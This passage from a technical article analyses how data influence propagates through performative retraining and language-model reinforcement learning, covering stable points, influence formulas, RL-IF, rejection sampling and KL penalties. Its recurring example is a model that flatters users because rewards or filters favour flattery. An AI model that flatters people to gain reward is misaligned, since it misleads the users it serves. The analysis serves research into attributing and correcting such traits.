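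The same can happen with a trait. Suppose a language model alternates during training between flattering users and contradicting them, and half of its checkpoints show each habit. A mixture of the checkpoints could be stable with a flattery rate of 50 per cent, even though the last checkpoint flatters nearly always or hardly ever. The theorem would explain the average over the run, in the sense that no single fixed model would have had a much lower loss on the run's data. It would not explain why the final model flatters, which could depend on which round happened to be last or on a few episodes shortly before it.

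The algorithm in the follow-up paper can produce mixtures with a slightly stronger property, which Farina and Perdomo call EVI-stability (after expected variational inequalities). They prove that when feedback is weak enough that $\rho\le1$, and the loss meets the conditions of the contraction theorem, averaging the parameters of such a mixture gives a single model that is stable to within $\delta$. This averaged model is not the last checkpoint, and in a neural network its behaviour may differ from the average behaviour of the models in the mixture. Of the results above, only the contraction theorem and its counterparts for gradient descent place the last model near a unique stable point, and they need $\rho<1$.

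Without such a guarantee, one can still test the last checkpoint by collecting data under it alone, then continuing to train with fresh data from each new model. If the trait disappears, the checkpoint was not at a stable point that sustains it. If the trait persists, the loss and the data the model now produces are enough to maintain it, but earlier episodes may still have determined which of several stable points the run reached.

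## Formulas for the influence of data that depend on the model

Koh and Liang's influence function gives the effect of reweighting a data point while the rest of the dataset stays the same. When the data depend on the model, reweighting a point changes the model, which then changes the rest of the data. Near a stable point, we need only one more matrix to account for this, the derivative of the retraining map $G$.

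### The derivative of the retraining map

Suppose we change the deployed model $\theta$ slightly, collect the data it now produces and refit. The derivative $\nabla G$ is the matrix that converts the change in the deployed model into the change in the refitted model. Gao and colleagues calculate it from the fact that refitting brings the average gradient to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\nabla\ell(z;G(\theta)) = 0 .$$

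Changing $\theta$ affects the left-hand side in two ways. It moves the refitted model, which changes the average gradient by $H\,\nabla G$, where $H$ is the average Hessian of the loss at $G(\theta)$. It also makes some data points more common and others rarer. Let $s$ be a point's distributional score, the relative change in its density, and let $g$ be the gradient of its loss at $G(\theta)$. The shift in the data then changes the average gradient by

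$$K=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,s^\top\big],$$

where the average is over the data that $\theta$ produces. The two changes must cancel, so $H\,\nabla G+K=0$ and

$$\nabla G(\theta)=-H^{-1}K .$$

The matrix $K$ is large when the points that become more common all move the model's parameters in the same direction. It is zero when the data do not depend on the model, or when they depend on it only in ways that leave the average gradient unchanged. In the running example, where the loss is $\theta^2/2-z\theta$ and the data have mean $1+\varepsilon\theta$, a unit increase in the deployed $\theta$ raises the mean by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the average gradient by the same amount. Therefore $K=-\varepsilon$, and since $H=1$, $\nabla G=\varepsilon$.

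*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the same derivative for several learners that affect one another's data, such as competing banks. In that case $\nabla G$ also includes the effect of each bank's model on every other bank's next model, so a loan record can influence a bank that never held it.

### Persistent reweighting

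Both papers use $\nabla G$ to study sampling error. The influence formula below follows directly from their derivative, but it is not a theorem in either paper.

Give a data point $z$ a small extra weight $w$ in every round, and let $G(\theta,w)$ be the model that results from refitting with this weight. The stable point then depends on $w$ and satisfies

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}(w)=G\big(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}(w),\,w\big).$$

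Differentiating both sides at $w=0$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}}{dw}=\nabla G\,\frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}}{dw}-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}).$$

The last term is the classical influence of $z$, its effect on a single refit with the rest of the data unchanged. The term before it is the feedback. Solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}}{dw}=(I-\nabla G)^{-1}\big(-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})\big)=-W^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}),\qquad W=H+K .$$

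The second equality holds because $H(I-\nabla G)=H+K$. The formula is the classical one with $W$ in place of $H$. The Hessian $H$ measures the resistance to moving the model when the data stay fixed, and $W$ measures that resistance when the data respond to the model. In the running example $W=1-\varepsilon$, so positive feedback lowers the resistance and self-negating feedback raises it.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.25$ and a record with the value 5 makes up a thousandth of the data in every round. The stable point is $4/3$, so the gradient at this record is $4/3-5$, or about −3.67. The classical formula gives a shift of 0.0037, and the new one gives $0.0037/0.75$, or 0.0049.

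With several parameters, the feedback can also change the direction of the influence. Suppose one parameter controls the length of a model's responses and another controls how often it flatters the user. Each persists through retraining at half its strength, and longer responses in one round also lead to more flattery in the next:

$$\nabla G=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-\nabla G)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1.6&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

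Suppose a data source has a classical influence of one unit of length and no flattery. If it is present in every round, it ends up adding two units of length and 1.6 units of flattery. An estimate based on a single refit would attribute none of the flattery to the source.

The formula also applies to a whole source of data if we replace $\nabla\ell(z)$ with the average gradient over the source. It remains valid when the source responds to the model, since that response only matters at second order in $w$. However, the formula is only reliable for small changes in weight. In the running example at $\varepsilon=0.9$, where the stable point is 10, suppose that a single source contributes the entire feedback term $0.9\theta$. Reducing this term by 1 per cent lowers the stable point to 9.17, close to the 9.1 that the formula predicts. Removing the term lowers the stable point to 1, but extrapolating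 the formula gives −80. The formula fails because removing the source also removes the feedback, which the formula holds constant. Finding the effect of dropping an entire component of the reward therefore requires retraining without it.

### One-off removal

A one-off change to the data shifts the next model by the classical influence, but later refits use unaltered procedures. The only trace of the change is the shifted model itself, and each further round multiplies the shift by $\nabla G$. After $k$ further rounds near a stable point, the remaining shift is

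$$(\nabla G)^k\big(-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})\big)$$

per unit of weight. A persistent change adds a new shift of this kind in every round, while the earlier ones fade. Its total effect is the sum $I+\nabla G+(\nabla G)^2+\dots$ applied to the classical influence. This sum equals $(I-\nabla G)^{-1}$ whenever the powers of $\nabla G$ shrink to zero, which the contraction condition $\rho<1$ guarantees.

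In the running example, let $\delta$ be the shift that the change causes in one refit.

| Feedback $\varepsilon$ | One-off shift after five further rounds | Persistent shift after five further rounds | Persistent shift in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.001δ | 0.80δ | 0.80δ |
| 0.25 | 0.001δ | 1.33δ | 1.33δ |
| 0.9 | 0.59δ | 4.69δ | 10δ |
| 1 | δ | 6δ | none (grows by δ each round) |
| 1.5 | 7.6δ | 20.8δ | none (grows ever faster) |

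At $\varepsilon=0.25$, deleting data from a single round has almost no effect five rounds later, while deleting similar data from every round has a third more effect than the classical formula predicts. Someone who tested only the single-round deletion would conclude that the data did not matter. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, the shift from a single-round deletion is still more than half its original size after five rounds, and the shift from deleting data every round is still less than half its limit.

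Above $\varepsilon=1$ a one-off shift grows, so an early batch can have more influence than a late one. The formula for persistent influence still gives a value there, but that value is misleading about how the model shifts. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ it gives $\delta/(1-1.5)=-2\delta$, which is the correct shift of the stable point at $-2$. But retraining moves the model away from that point, and after five further rounds the model has shifted in the opposite direction, by $+20.8\delta$. One therefore has to check that the run is approaching the stable point before using the formula.

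A one-off change can also have a delayed effect. In the example with length and flattery, a single round that adds one unit of length adds no flattery at first, so a check immediately after that round would miss the effect. The extra flattery is 0.4 units after each of the next two rounds, then falls to 0.3 and continues to fade.

### The same matrix in the average of a run

The matrix $W$ already appears in the theory of stochastic gradient descent on performative data. The average gradient of a model on its own data, $F(\theta)$, is zero at the stable point and has derivative $W$ there. A step of size $\eta$ therefore multiplies the displacement from the stable point by approximately $I-\eta W$ and adds some noise, because the step estimates the average gradient from a single data point.

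Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, follow this recursion through a whole run to find the error in the average of all its models. They let the step size vary, but a constant step shows why $W^{-1}$ appears. A noisy gradient first shifts the model by $\eta$ times the noise. One step later the shift is $(I-\eta W)\eta$ times the noise, then $(I-\eta W)^2\eta$ times, and so on. The sum of all these shifts is $W^{-1}$ times the noise. Each data point therefore moves the average of $T$ models by about $-W^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)/T$, and the covariance of the average is approximately

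$$\frac1T\,W^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})\big)\,W^{-\top}.$$

The effect of a persistent reweighting on the final model adds up the same series as the effect of a one-off reweighting on the average of a run. The final model contains one-off shifts from every earlier round, each faded by a different amount, while the average contains a single one-off shift at every stage of its fading.

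Which data deserve credit therefore depends on whether the developer releases the averaged model or the last checkpoint. In the averaged model, a point from an early round has about as much influence as an equally strong point from a late round, unless the late point came so near the end that its effects had no time to accumulate. In the last checkpoint, the early point's influence has mostly faded if $\rho$ is well below 1.

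### Sampling error as a series of one-off changes

Even if nobody alters the data, the random error in each round's sample shifts the next model. To track how these errors build up, Gao and colleagues compare the actual models with the sequence that unlimited data in every round would have produced. If each round has $n$ data points, the difference after round $t$ is approximately normal with covariance $V_t/n$. Both sequences start from the same model, so $V_0$ is zero. With $J_t$ as shorthand for $\nabla G(\theta_t)$, the next round's covariance is

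$$V_{t+1}=\Sigma_t+J_tV_tJ_t^\top,\qquad \Sigma_t=H^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla\ell)\,H^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_t$ is the usual sampling covariance of a single refit. The other term is the error from earlier rounds, propagated once more through $\nabla G$. Zhang and colleagues derive the same recursion and also write it as a sum with one term per round, which shows how much each round contributes to the final uncertainty. They prove that, under regularity conditions, no other regular estimator based on such data has a smaller covariance in large samples.

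In the running example, suppose each refit adds variance $v$. The recursion becomes $V_{t+1}=\varepsilon^2V_t+v$, which converges to $v/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon=0.9$ this limit is 5.3 times $v$, and the last round's sample accounts for only 19 per cent of it. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the last round alone would therefore cover the true value only about 61 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in a simulated lending market with strong feedback. Nominal 95 per cent intervals that ignored the inherited error covered the true value in 88.8 per cent of the simulations, while intervals based on the recursion covered it in 94.7 per cent.

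Independent errors partly cancel, so the loop amplifies them less than it amplifies a persistent change in the data. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, a persistent shift grows tenfold, while the standard deviation of the noise grows by a factor of 2.3. Strong feedback therefore makes the effect of a persistent source easier to detect, by a factor of about 4.4 in this case, provided the loop still settles. If a one-off change occurs five rounds before the end, its signal-to-noise ratio at the end is about a quarter of the ratio immediately after the same change in a loop without inherited error.

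To use any of these formulas, one needs the distributional score or at least its average product with the gradient. When a designer knows the probabilities with which a system generates its data, the score follows from them directly. Otherwise Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered models. For any function $h$ of the data,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,h(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\Big[h(z)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\log p(z;\theta)\Big].$$

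We can measure the left-hand side by raising the $j$-th parameter a little, deploying the altered model, and seeing how much the average of $h$ changes. Gao and colleagues choose a family of candidate functions and look for the one closest to the true score in mean squared error. They can find it without observing the true score, because the part of the squared error that depends on both the score and the candidate is an average product of this kind.

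A small alteration makes the estimate noisy. Suppose we want to measure $\varepsilon$ in the running example by comparing the data at $\theta$ and $\theta+0.1$, with 10,000 points from each and a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.014, and dividing by 0.1 raises this to 0.14. This is too large to distinguish $\varepsilon=0.75$ from $\varepsilon=0.9$, even though their persistent multipliers are 4 and 10. A larger alteration reduces the noise, but if the response is curved, the estimate is the average slope over a wide range rather than the slope at $\theta$. The method also requires one altered deployment per parameter in every round, which is feasible for a handful of parameters but not for billions.

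### Following a deletion through a finite run

The stable-point formula assumes that training continues until the loop settles. Reinforcement learning of a language model may stop long before that, and each round takes a limited number of gradient steps instead of refitting the model completely. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for this case that does not involve a stable point.

In round $t$, training takes $M$ gradient steps on minibatches of $b$ samples from the round's rollouts. Let $\theta_t^{(j)}$ be the model after step $j$, so $\theta_t^{(0)}$ is the model that generated the round's rollouts. Liu and colleagues delete one sample $z$ from step $l$ of round $k$. They define RL-LOO (for leave-one-out) as the influence of $z$ on a measured property $f$ under the resampled counterfactual.

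Their estimator, RL-IF, approximates this influence without retraining. It reduces the weight of $z$ by a tiny amount and calculates how fast every later model shifts in response. Let $u_j$ be this shift after step $j$ of a round, and $u_0$ the shift at the start of the round. The deletion cancels a gradient step on $z$, so immediately afterwards

$$u_l=\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_k^{(l-1)}).$$

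For the rest of round $k$ the rollouts already exist, and only the optimization effect operates. From round $k+1$ onwards there are two terms:

$$u_j=A_ju_{j-1}+B_ju_0 .$$

With sums over the samples $x$ in the minibatch, the matrices for step $j$ of round $t$ are

$$A_j=I-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla^2\ell(x;\theta_t^{(j-1)}),\qquad B_j=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t^{(j-1)})\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x;\theta_t^{(0)})^\top .$$

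The matrix $A$ describes the optimization effect. A shifted model has different gradients on the same samples, and where the loss curves upwards, this difference moves the model back towards its original path. The matrix $B$ describes the sampling effect. It multiplies $u_0$, the shift at the start of the round, because the model at that moment generated all of the round's rollouts. The estimated influence is the inner product of $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ with the shift in the final model $\theta_T$. Liu and colleagues compute it by working backwards from $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ to the start of training, so a single pass gives the influence of every sample in the run.

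The sum in $A$ estimates $H$, and the sum in $B$ estimates $K$. With one gradient step per round, $A+B$ is therefore approximately $I-\eta(H+K)$, which near a stable point is the same factor $I-\eta W$ that Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy use. With many steps per round, the recursion approaches full refitting. In the running example, $M$ steps of size $\eta$ multiply a shift by

$$(1-\eta)^M+\varepsilon\big(1-(1-\eta)^M\big).$$

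The first part is the old shift that remains after the optimizer partly corrects it, and the second is the part that the shifted data put back. As $M$ grows, the factor tends to $\varepsilon$, which is $\nabla G$.

Setting $B$ to zero leaves only the first part. Liu and colleagues call this version RL-IF-opt and use it in their data filter because it takes less compute and did about as well as the full version in most of their tests. The error from dropping $B$ depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. With $\varepsilon=0.9$, 32 steps per round and $\eta=0.0001$, 99.8 per cent of a one-off shift remains after five rounds under the full recursion and 98.4 per cent with $B=0$, so the omission hardly matters. With $\eta=0.05$, the figures are 66 per cent and 0.03 per cent. If a source of data is present in every round and training runs until it settles, the version without $B$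 gives the classical influence $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ and misses the multiplier of 10. Agreement over a short window is therefore no evidence that the two versions would agree over a full training run.

The product of $A$ matrices alone is the right formula when later data are fixed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use it for ordinary training, where each example appears at a particular step and the later batches stay the same. Unlike the classical influence function, their method can give different scores to identical examples at different points in the run. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they found that average influence was high briefly at the start, stayed low for most of training, and rose again towards the end.

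They also show how later examples reduce the influence of earlier ones. If a model reads a text about quantum computing early on and many similar texts later, the first text has little influence on the final model, since the later ones would have taught the same material without it. In a frozen replay of the flattery example, the later flattering responses reduce the influence of the first one in the same way. The matrix $B$ restores the influence that the first response had by causing later ones, but later responses that would have occurred anyway still reduce its influence.

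The recursion is still a first-order approximation, though Liu and colleagues prove a bound on its error under smoothness assumptions. It also assumes plain gradient steps, while developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step according to past gradients.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

The matrix $B$ describes how the average gradient responds when the model's distribution shifts. An actual rerun draws particular rollouts from that distribution, which makes RL-LOO a random quantity. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should build this randomness into its definition. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of a measured property over repeated training runs, and $\mu_{-z}$ the distribution when $z$ is absent. They define the influence of $z$ as a difference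 between the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta(\mu\,\Vert\,\mu_{-z}),$$

where $\Delta$ may be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or a Wasserstein distance.

Different measures of influence can rank data points differently. In one regression example, the data point with the largest effect on the average prediction was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. The distinction also matters for traits such as flattery. Suppose one training procedure always produces a model that flatters 10 per cent of the time, while another produces a model that always flatters in one run out of ten and a model that never flatters in the other nine. Both have the same average flattery rate, so data that turned the first procedure into the second would have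 no influence on the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues study fixed datasets, where the randomness comes from the initial weights and the order of the batches. Their definition also applies directly to reinforcement learning, where sampled rollouts add more randomness. Using the same random seed with and without the deletion helps only at first, because once one sampled word differs, the rest of the response may differ too.

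They also use the definition to reinterpret earlier researchers' poor results for leave-one-out estimates. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of final models very little, so a weak match between the estimates and a few actual retrainings may reflect noise rather than a faulty method. Suppose a model's flattery rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and deleting one rollout changes the expected rate by 0.05 points. Detecting this change with 80 per cent probability in a standard test at the 5 per cent level would take about 25,000 runs with the rollout and as many without it. A handful of runs would be enough if removing a source from every round changed the rate by 5 points.

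The distributional view also gives the classical formula a firmer basis in neural networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is well defined only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate, and that the standard repairs change what it estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula can nevertheless arise as a limit in long training runs. They assume, among other conditions, that the steps shrink at a suitable rate and that the run settles at a local minimum, but they do not require a convex loss. Each trained model then has its own influence formula, which applies at the minimum it reached. Adding the predicted shift to each model gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced. The formula misses changes along directions in which the loss is flat, although these made little difference to their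 experimental measurements. The proof assumes fixed data, so it justifies using $H^{-1}$ but not $W^{-1}$.

Both kinds of local formula also miss changes in which stable point a run reaches. In the loop where the data have mean $\tanh(2\theta)$, retraining ends near 0.96 or −0.96. At both points $\nabla G$ is about 0.17, so the formula predicts that a one-off deletion in an early round will have no lasting effect. The RL-IF recursion gives the same result, because its factors along any run that settles at one of these points multiply to nearly zero. But if the deletion lowers the chance of ending near 0.96 from 60 to 50 per cent, the average final parameter falls by about 0.19, even though the two end points have not moved. Detecting this effect requires running the loop many times with and without the deleted batch and counting how often each outcome occurs.

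## How language-model reinforcement learning fits the framework

To apply the theory to a language model, we have to decide what counts as the data and the loss. A data point $z$ is a rollout, and the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the model's output distribution, written $\pi_\theta$. (In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a *policy*.) The loss depends on the training method, and the same method can be written with different losses. The choice of loss affects which models are stable and how much of an item's influence counts as a sampling effect.

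### Policy gradients

The simplest aim in reinforcement learning is a high average reward $r(z)$, which makes the loss $-r(z)$. This loss contains no parameters, so the decoupled risk

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(z)$$

does not depend on $\theta'$. Once the rollouts exist, their rewards are the same whatever model we compare with them. Every policy is therefore a stable point, even one that always earns the lowest possible reward, and stability tells us nothing about the policy.

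The performative risk still depends on $\theta$, because a different policy produces different rollouts. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient up to sign, and REINFORCE is the standard way to estimate it from samples. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is the distributional score. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a plain policy gradient improves only by steering and does no learning, because the loss on present data is constant in $\theta$. They connect steering with a platform's power over its users, and note that a firm without such power can only optimise against current conditions. A language model in training almost completely controls its data, because the data are its own outputs.

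Steering is much harder when the developer does not know the distribution map. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) proposed performative gradient descent for this case. They split the gradient into a loss term, which they average over the current data, and a distribution term, which requires the score. They assume that the data come from a known family, such as normal distributions, whose mean depends on $\theta$ in an unknown way. The algorithm estimates the mean after each deployment, then estimates how the mean changes with $\theta$ by comparing at least as many recent deployments as the model has parameters.

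The extra work can lead to a better solution. In one of their examples, the loss is $z\theta$ and the data have mean $a_1\theta+a_0$. If repeated gradient steps on the loss term alone converge, they end at $-a_0/a_1$, twice the optimum of $-a_0/2a_1$.

Unlike a bank with its borrowers, a language-model developer can follow the performative gradient directly, without these comparisons. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) points out that REINFORCE gives this gradient whenever the probability density of the distribution map is available. The log-probability of a language model's response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the developer can differentiate that sum exactly, even with billions of parameters.

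### Rejection sampling as retraining

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is closer to the bank's procedure. The model generates rollouts, a filter discards some of them, and the developer fits the next model to the rest by maximum likelihood. The loss on an accepted rollout is $-\log\pi_{\theta'}(z)$, which does depend on the model being fitted. If each refit runs to completion, the procedure is the repeated retraining of the earlier theorems, which the literature calls repeated risk minimisation.

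Let $c(z)$ be the probability that the filter accepts $z$. If the model can represent any distribution over responses, the best fit is the filtered distribution itself:

$$G(\pi)(z)=\frac{c(z)\,\pi(z)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,c}.$$

A model is a stable point if it reproduces its own filtered output, which requires $c$ to be the same for every response it gives. With a strict pass-or-fail filter, every model that gives only passing responses is stable.

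Suppose that on some mathematics problem a model gives a correct answer with a flattering opening 30 per cent of the time, a correct answer without one 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The filter checks only whether the answer is correct. After one refit, all the answers are correct and 75 per cent of them open with flattery. Further rounds don't change that rate, because it was already the rate of flattery among the starting model's correct answers and the filter doesn't select for or against flattery.

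Removing half of the accepted flattering responses from the first round also has a permanent effect. The rate of flattery after refitting is 60 per cent and stays there, because retraining preserves in full any change in the proportions of equally acceptable responses, as in the running example at $\varepsilon=1$.

The result is different if the filter favours flattery. If it accepts 90 per cent of flattering responses and 60 per cent of the others, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. A model that starts with 10 per cent flattering responses reaches 86 per cent after ten rounds and then approaches 100 per cent. Every model that flatters at all approaches the same limit, so after enough rounds the trait is due to the filter rather than the starting model. A model that never flatters is also stable, because retraining leaves it unchanged, but if it starts to flatter even slightly,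 retraining increases the flattery.

A fixed supply of outside data also removes the dependence on the starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem by Bertrand and colleagues (2023) that retraining a generative model on its own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. In the example with the strict filter, suppose that half of every round's data consists of human-written answers, 20 per cent of which are flattering. Each round then halves the distance between the model's flattery rate and 20 per cent, wherever the model started.

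Rejection sampling and the policy gradient give the same expected update, up to scale, if the developer takes only one gradient step before sampling again. The expected step is then proportional to $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}[c(z)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)]$, which is REINFORCE with $c$ as the reward. The same parameter change is therefore learning under the rejection-sampling loss and steering under the policy-gradient loss.

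### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use the common form, which subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z))$ from the reward of each rollout. (From here on, $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, not the smoothness constant of the contraction theorem.) The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, so the objective is

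$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\,r(z)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To find its maximum, define

$$\pi^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(z)=\beta\log(\pi^*(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z))+\beta\log Z$, and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

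A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It depends on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the rollouts used in training.

Suppose the reference model flatters 10 per cent of the time, flattery earns an extra 0.2 in reward, and $\beta=0.1$. At the optimum, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which brings the rate to 45 per cent. Without the extra reward, the rate stays at 10 per cent. If training always reached the optimum, deleting rollouts would change neither rate, and only the reference model, the reward and the penalty could explain the trait.

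Actual runs can stop far from this optimum. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so a reward difference of only 0.001 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 22,000. The optimal policy would then give almost only the highest-scoring responses. They trained their policies for 6,000 PPO steps, and how close a policy gets to the optimum in a limited number of steps depends on where it starts and which responses it samples. A response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts may never appear in a run, however high its reward.

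The path also matters if the reference model moves. Suppose training proceeds in several stages with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and each stage starts from the last stage's optimum and uses it as the new reference. The final optimum is then

$$\pi_k(z)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{(r_1(z)+\dots+r_k(z))/\beta}.$$

The order of the rewards makes no difference, but the effect of an early mistake persists. If only the first stage rewarded flattery, the model in the example would remain at 45 per cent through any number of later stages that neither rewarded nor penalised it. Resetting to the original reference model at every stage would erase the mistake, and Wolf and colleagues found this the most robust choice in their experiments.

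The penalty makes stability even less informative. If the loss is $-r(z)+\beta\log(\pi_{\theta'}(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z))$, the model that produced the rollouts has the highest average loss on them, because no other model gives them a higher average log-probability. A full refit would lower the loss by making the model's own rollouts improbable, so no policy is stable. Yet every policy passes the weaker test of Li and Wai, because the average gradient at the current model is always zero. If we instead compute the penalty once for each rollout and treat it as part of the reward, every policy is stable again. The performative optimum is $\pi^*$ in both cases.

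### Two ways of dividing the same feedback

A policy with only two actions shows what this freedom means for attribution. Let the model flatter with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, let the rewards be $r_1$ for flattery and $r_0$ otherwise, and let $\Delta=r_1-r_0$. The average reward is $r_0+p\Delta$. Its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\Delta$ and its curvature is

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)\Delta .$$

The curvature determines whether a small shift in $\theta$, such as one caused by deleting a rollout, grows or shrinks. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the shift by $1+\eta\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\Delta$. When flattery earns a higher reward, the shift grows while the model flatters less than half the time and shrinks once it flatters more than half the time.

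The RL-IF recursion divides this factor between an optimization effect and a sampling effect. To see this for REINFORCE, suppose one model, which flatters with probability $q$, produces the rollouts, and another, which flatters with probability $p$, takes the gradient step. In ordinary training they are the same model, but treating them separately shows which one causes the curvature.

Implementations of REINFORCE usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. With the mean reward as the baseline, the remainder, called the *advantage*, is $(1-q)\Delta$ for flattery and $-q\Delta$ otherwise. The scores of the two actions are $1-p$ and $-p$. The expected update is therefore

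$$q(1-q)\Delta(1-p)+(1-q)(-q\Delta)(-p)=q(1-q)\Delta .$$

The probability $p$ cancels, so if the rollouts stay fixed, shifting the model that trains on them does not change the next expected update. The optimization effect therefore neither enlarges nor reduces the shift, and all the curvature comes from $q$, through the sampling effect.

PPO uses a different form, because it makes several updates on the same rollouts. It multiplies each rollout's contribution by an *importance weight*, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. The weights are $p/q$ for flattery and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ otherwise. With fixed advantages $a_1$ and $a_0$, the expected update is

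$$q\,\frac{p}{q}\,a_1(1-p)+(1-q)\,\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,a_0(-p)=p(1-p)(a_1-a_0)=p(1-p)\Delta .$$

This time $q$ cancels, so the expected update does not depend on which policy generated the rollouts, and all the curvature comes from the optimization effect.

Even the baseline changes how the curvature divides into its two parts. The table gives both parts at $p=q=0.25$, with a reward of 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise.

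| Form of the objective | Optimization part | Sampling part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, mean-reward baseline | 0 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | −0.047 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline, 10 added to both rewards | −1.922 | 2.016 | 0.094 |
| Importance weights, fixed advantages | 0.094 | 0 | 0.094 |

When the two models are the same, all four forms make the same expected update. With one update per round and enough rollouts to average out the noise, they produce the same sequence of models. Whether most of a rollout's influence ran through later sampling therefore depends as much on the chosen objective as on the rollout. The total influence does not depend on the objective, and the resampled counterfactual measures this total.

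The frozen-data counterfactual depends on whether the update uses importance weights. With REINFORCE and a mean-reward baseline, a frozen replay carries a shift forward unchanged and misses its growth or decay. With importance weights, a frozen replay agrees with the resampled counterfactual in expectation, because the weights correct for the rollouts having come from a different model. This may help explain why RL-IF-opt lost so little accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues, who trained with PPO.

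The correction is unreliable for long responses. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if a model makes each of 500 tokens 1 per cent more likely, the weight is about 145. A few such rollouts can dominate an estimate, and no weighting can make up for responses that the original model never gave. PPO also clips the weights, so $q$ no longer cancels exactly. Wolf and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.2, which means that a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy's gradient once its weight exceeds 1.2.

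### Environments that respond to the policy

So far, the reward for a given response has not depended on the policy. That is reasonable when the reward comes from a program that checks answers, but less so when it comes from users who adapt to a chatbot. In an episode of several steps, the probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its reactions. If the environment's probabilities don't depend on the policy, they drop out of the score and the policy gradient is complete. Otherwise the score has an additional term that the developer cannot compute. A reward that depends on the policy adds another term that the policy gradient leaves out.

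*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies this case. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model where each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Both the rewards and these probabilities may depend on the policy in use. Stability and optimality mean the same as in prediction, with reward in place of loss, but only the environment's response now counts as performative. The learner may search over all policies within a fixed environment, so stability again rules out some policies.

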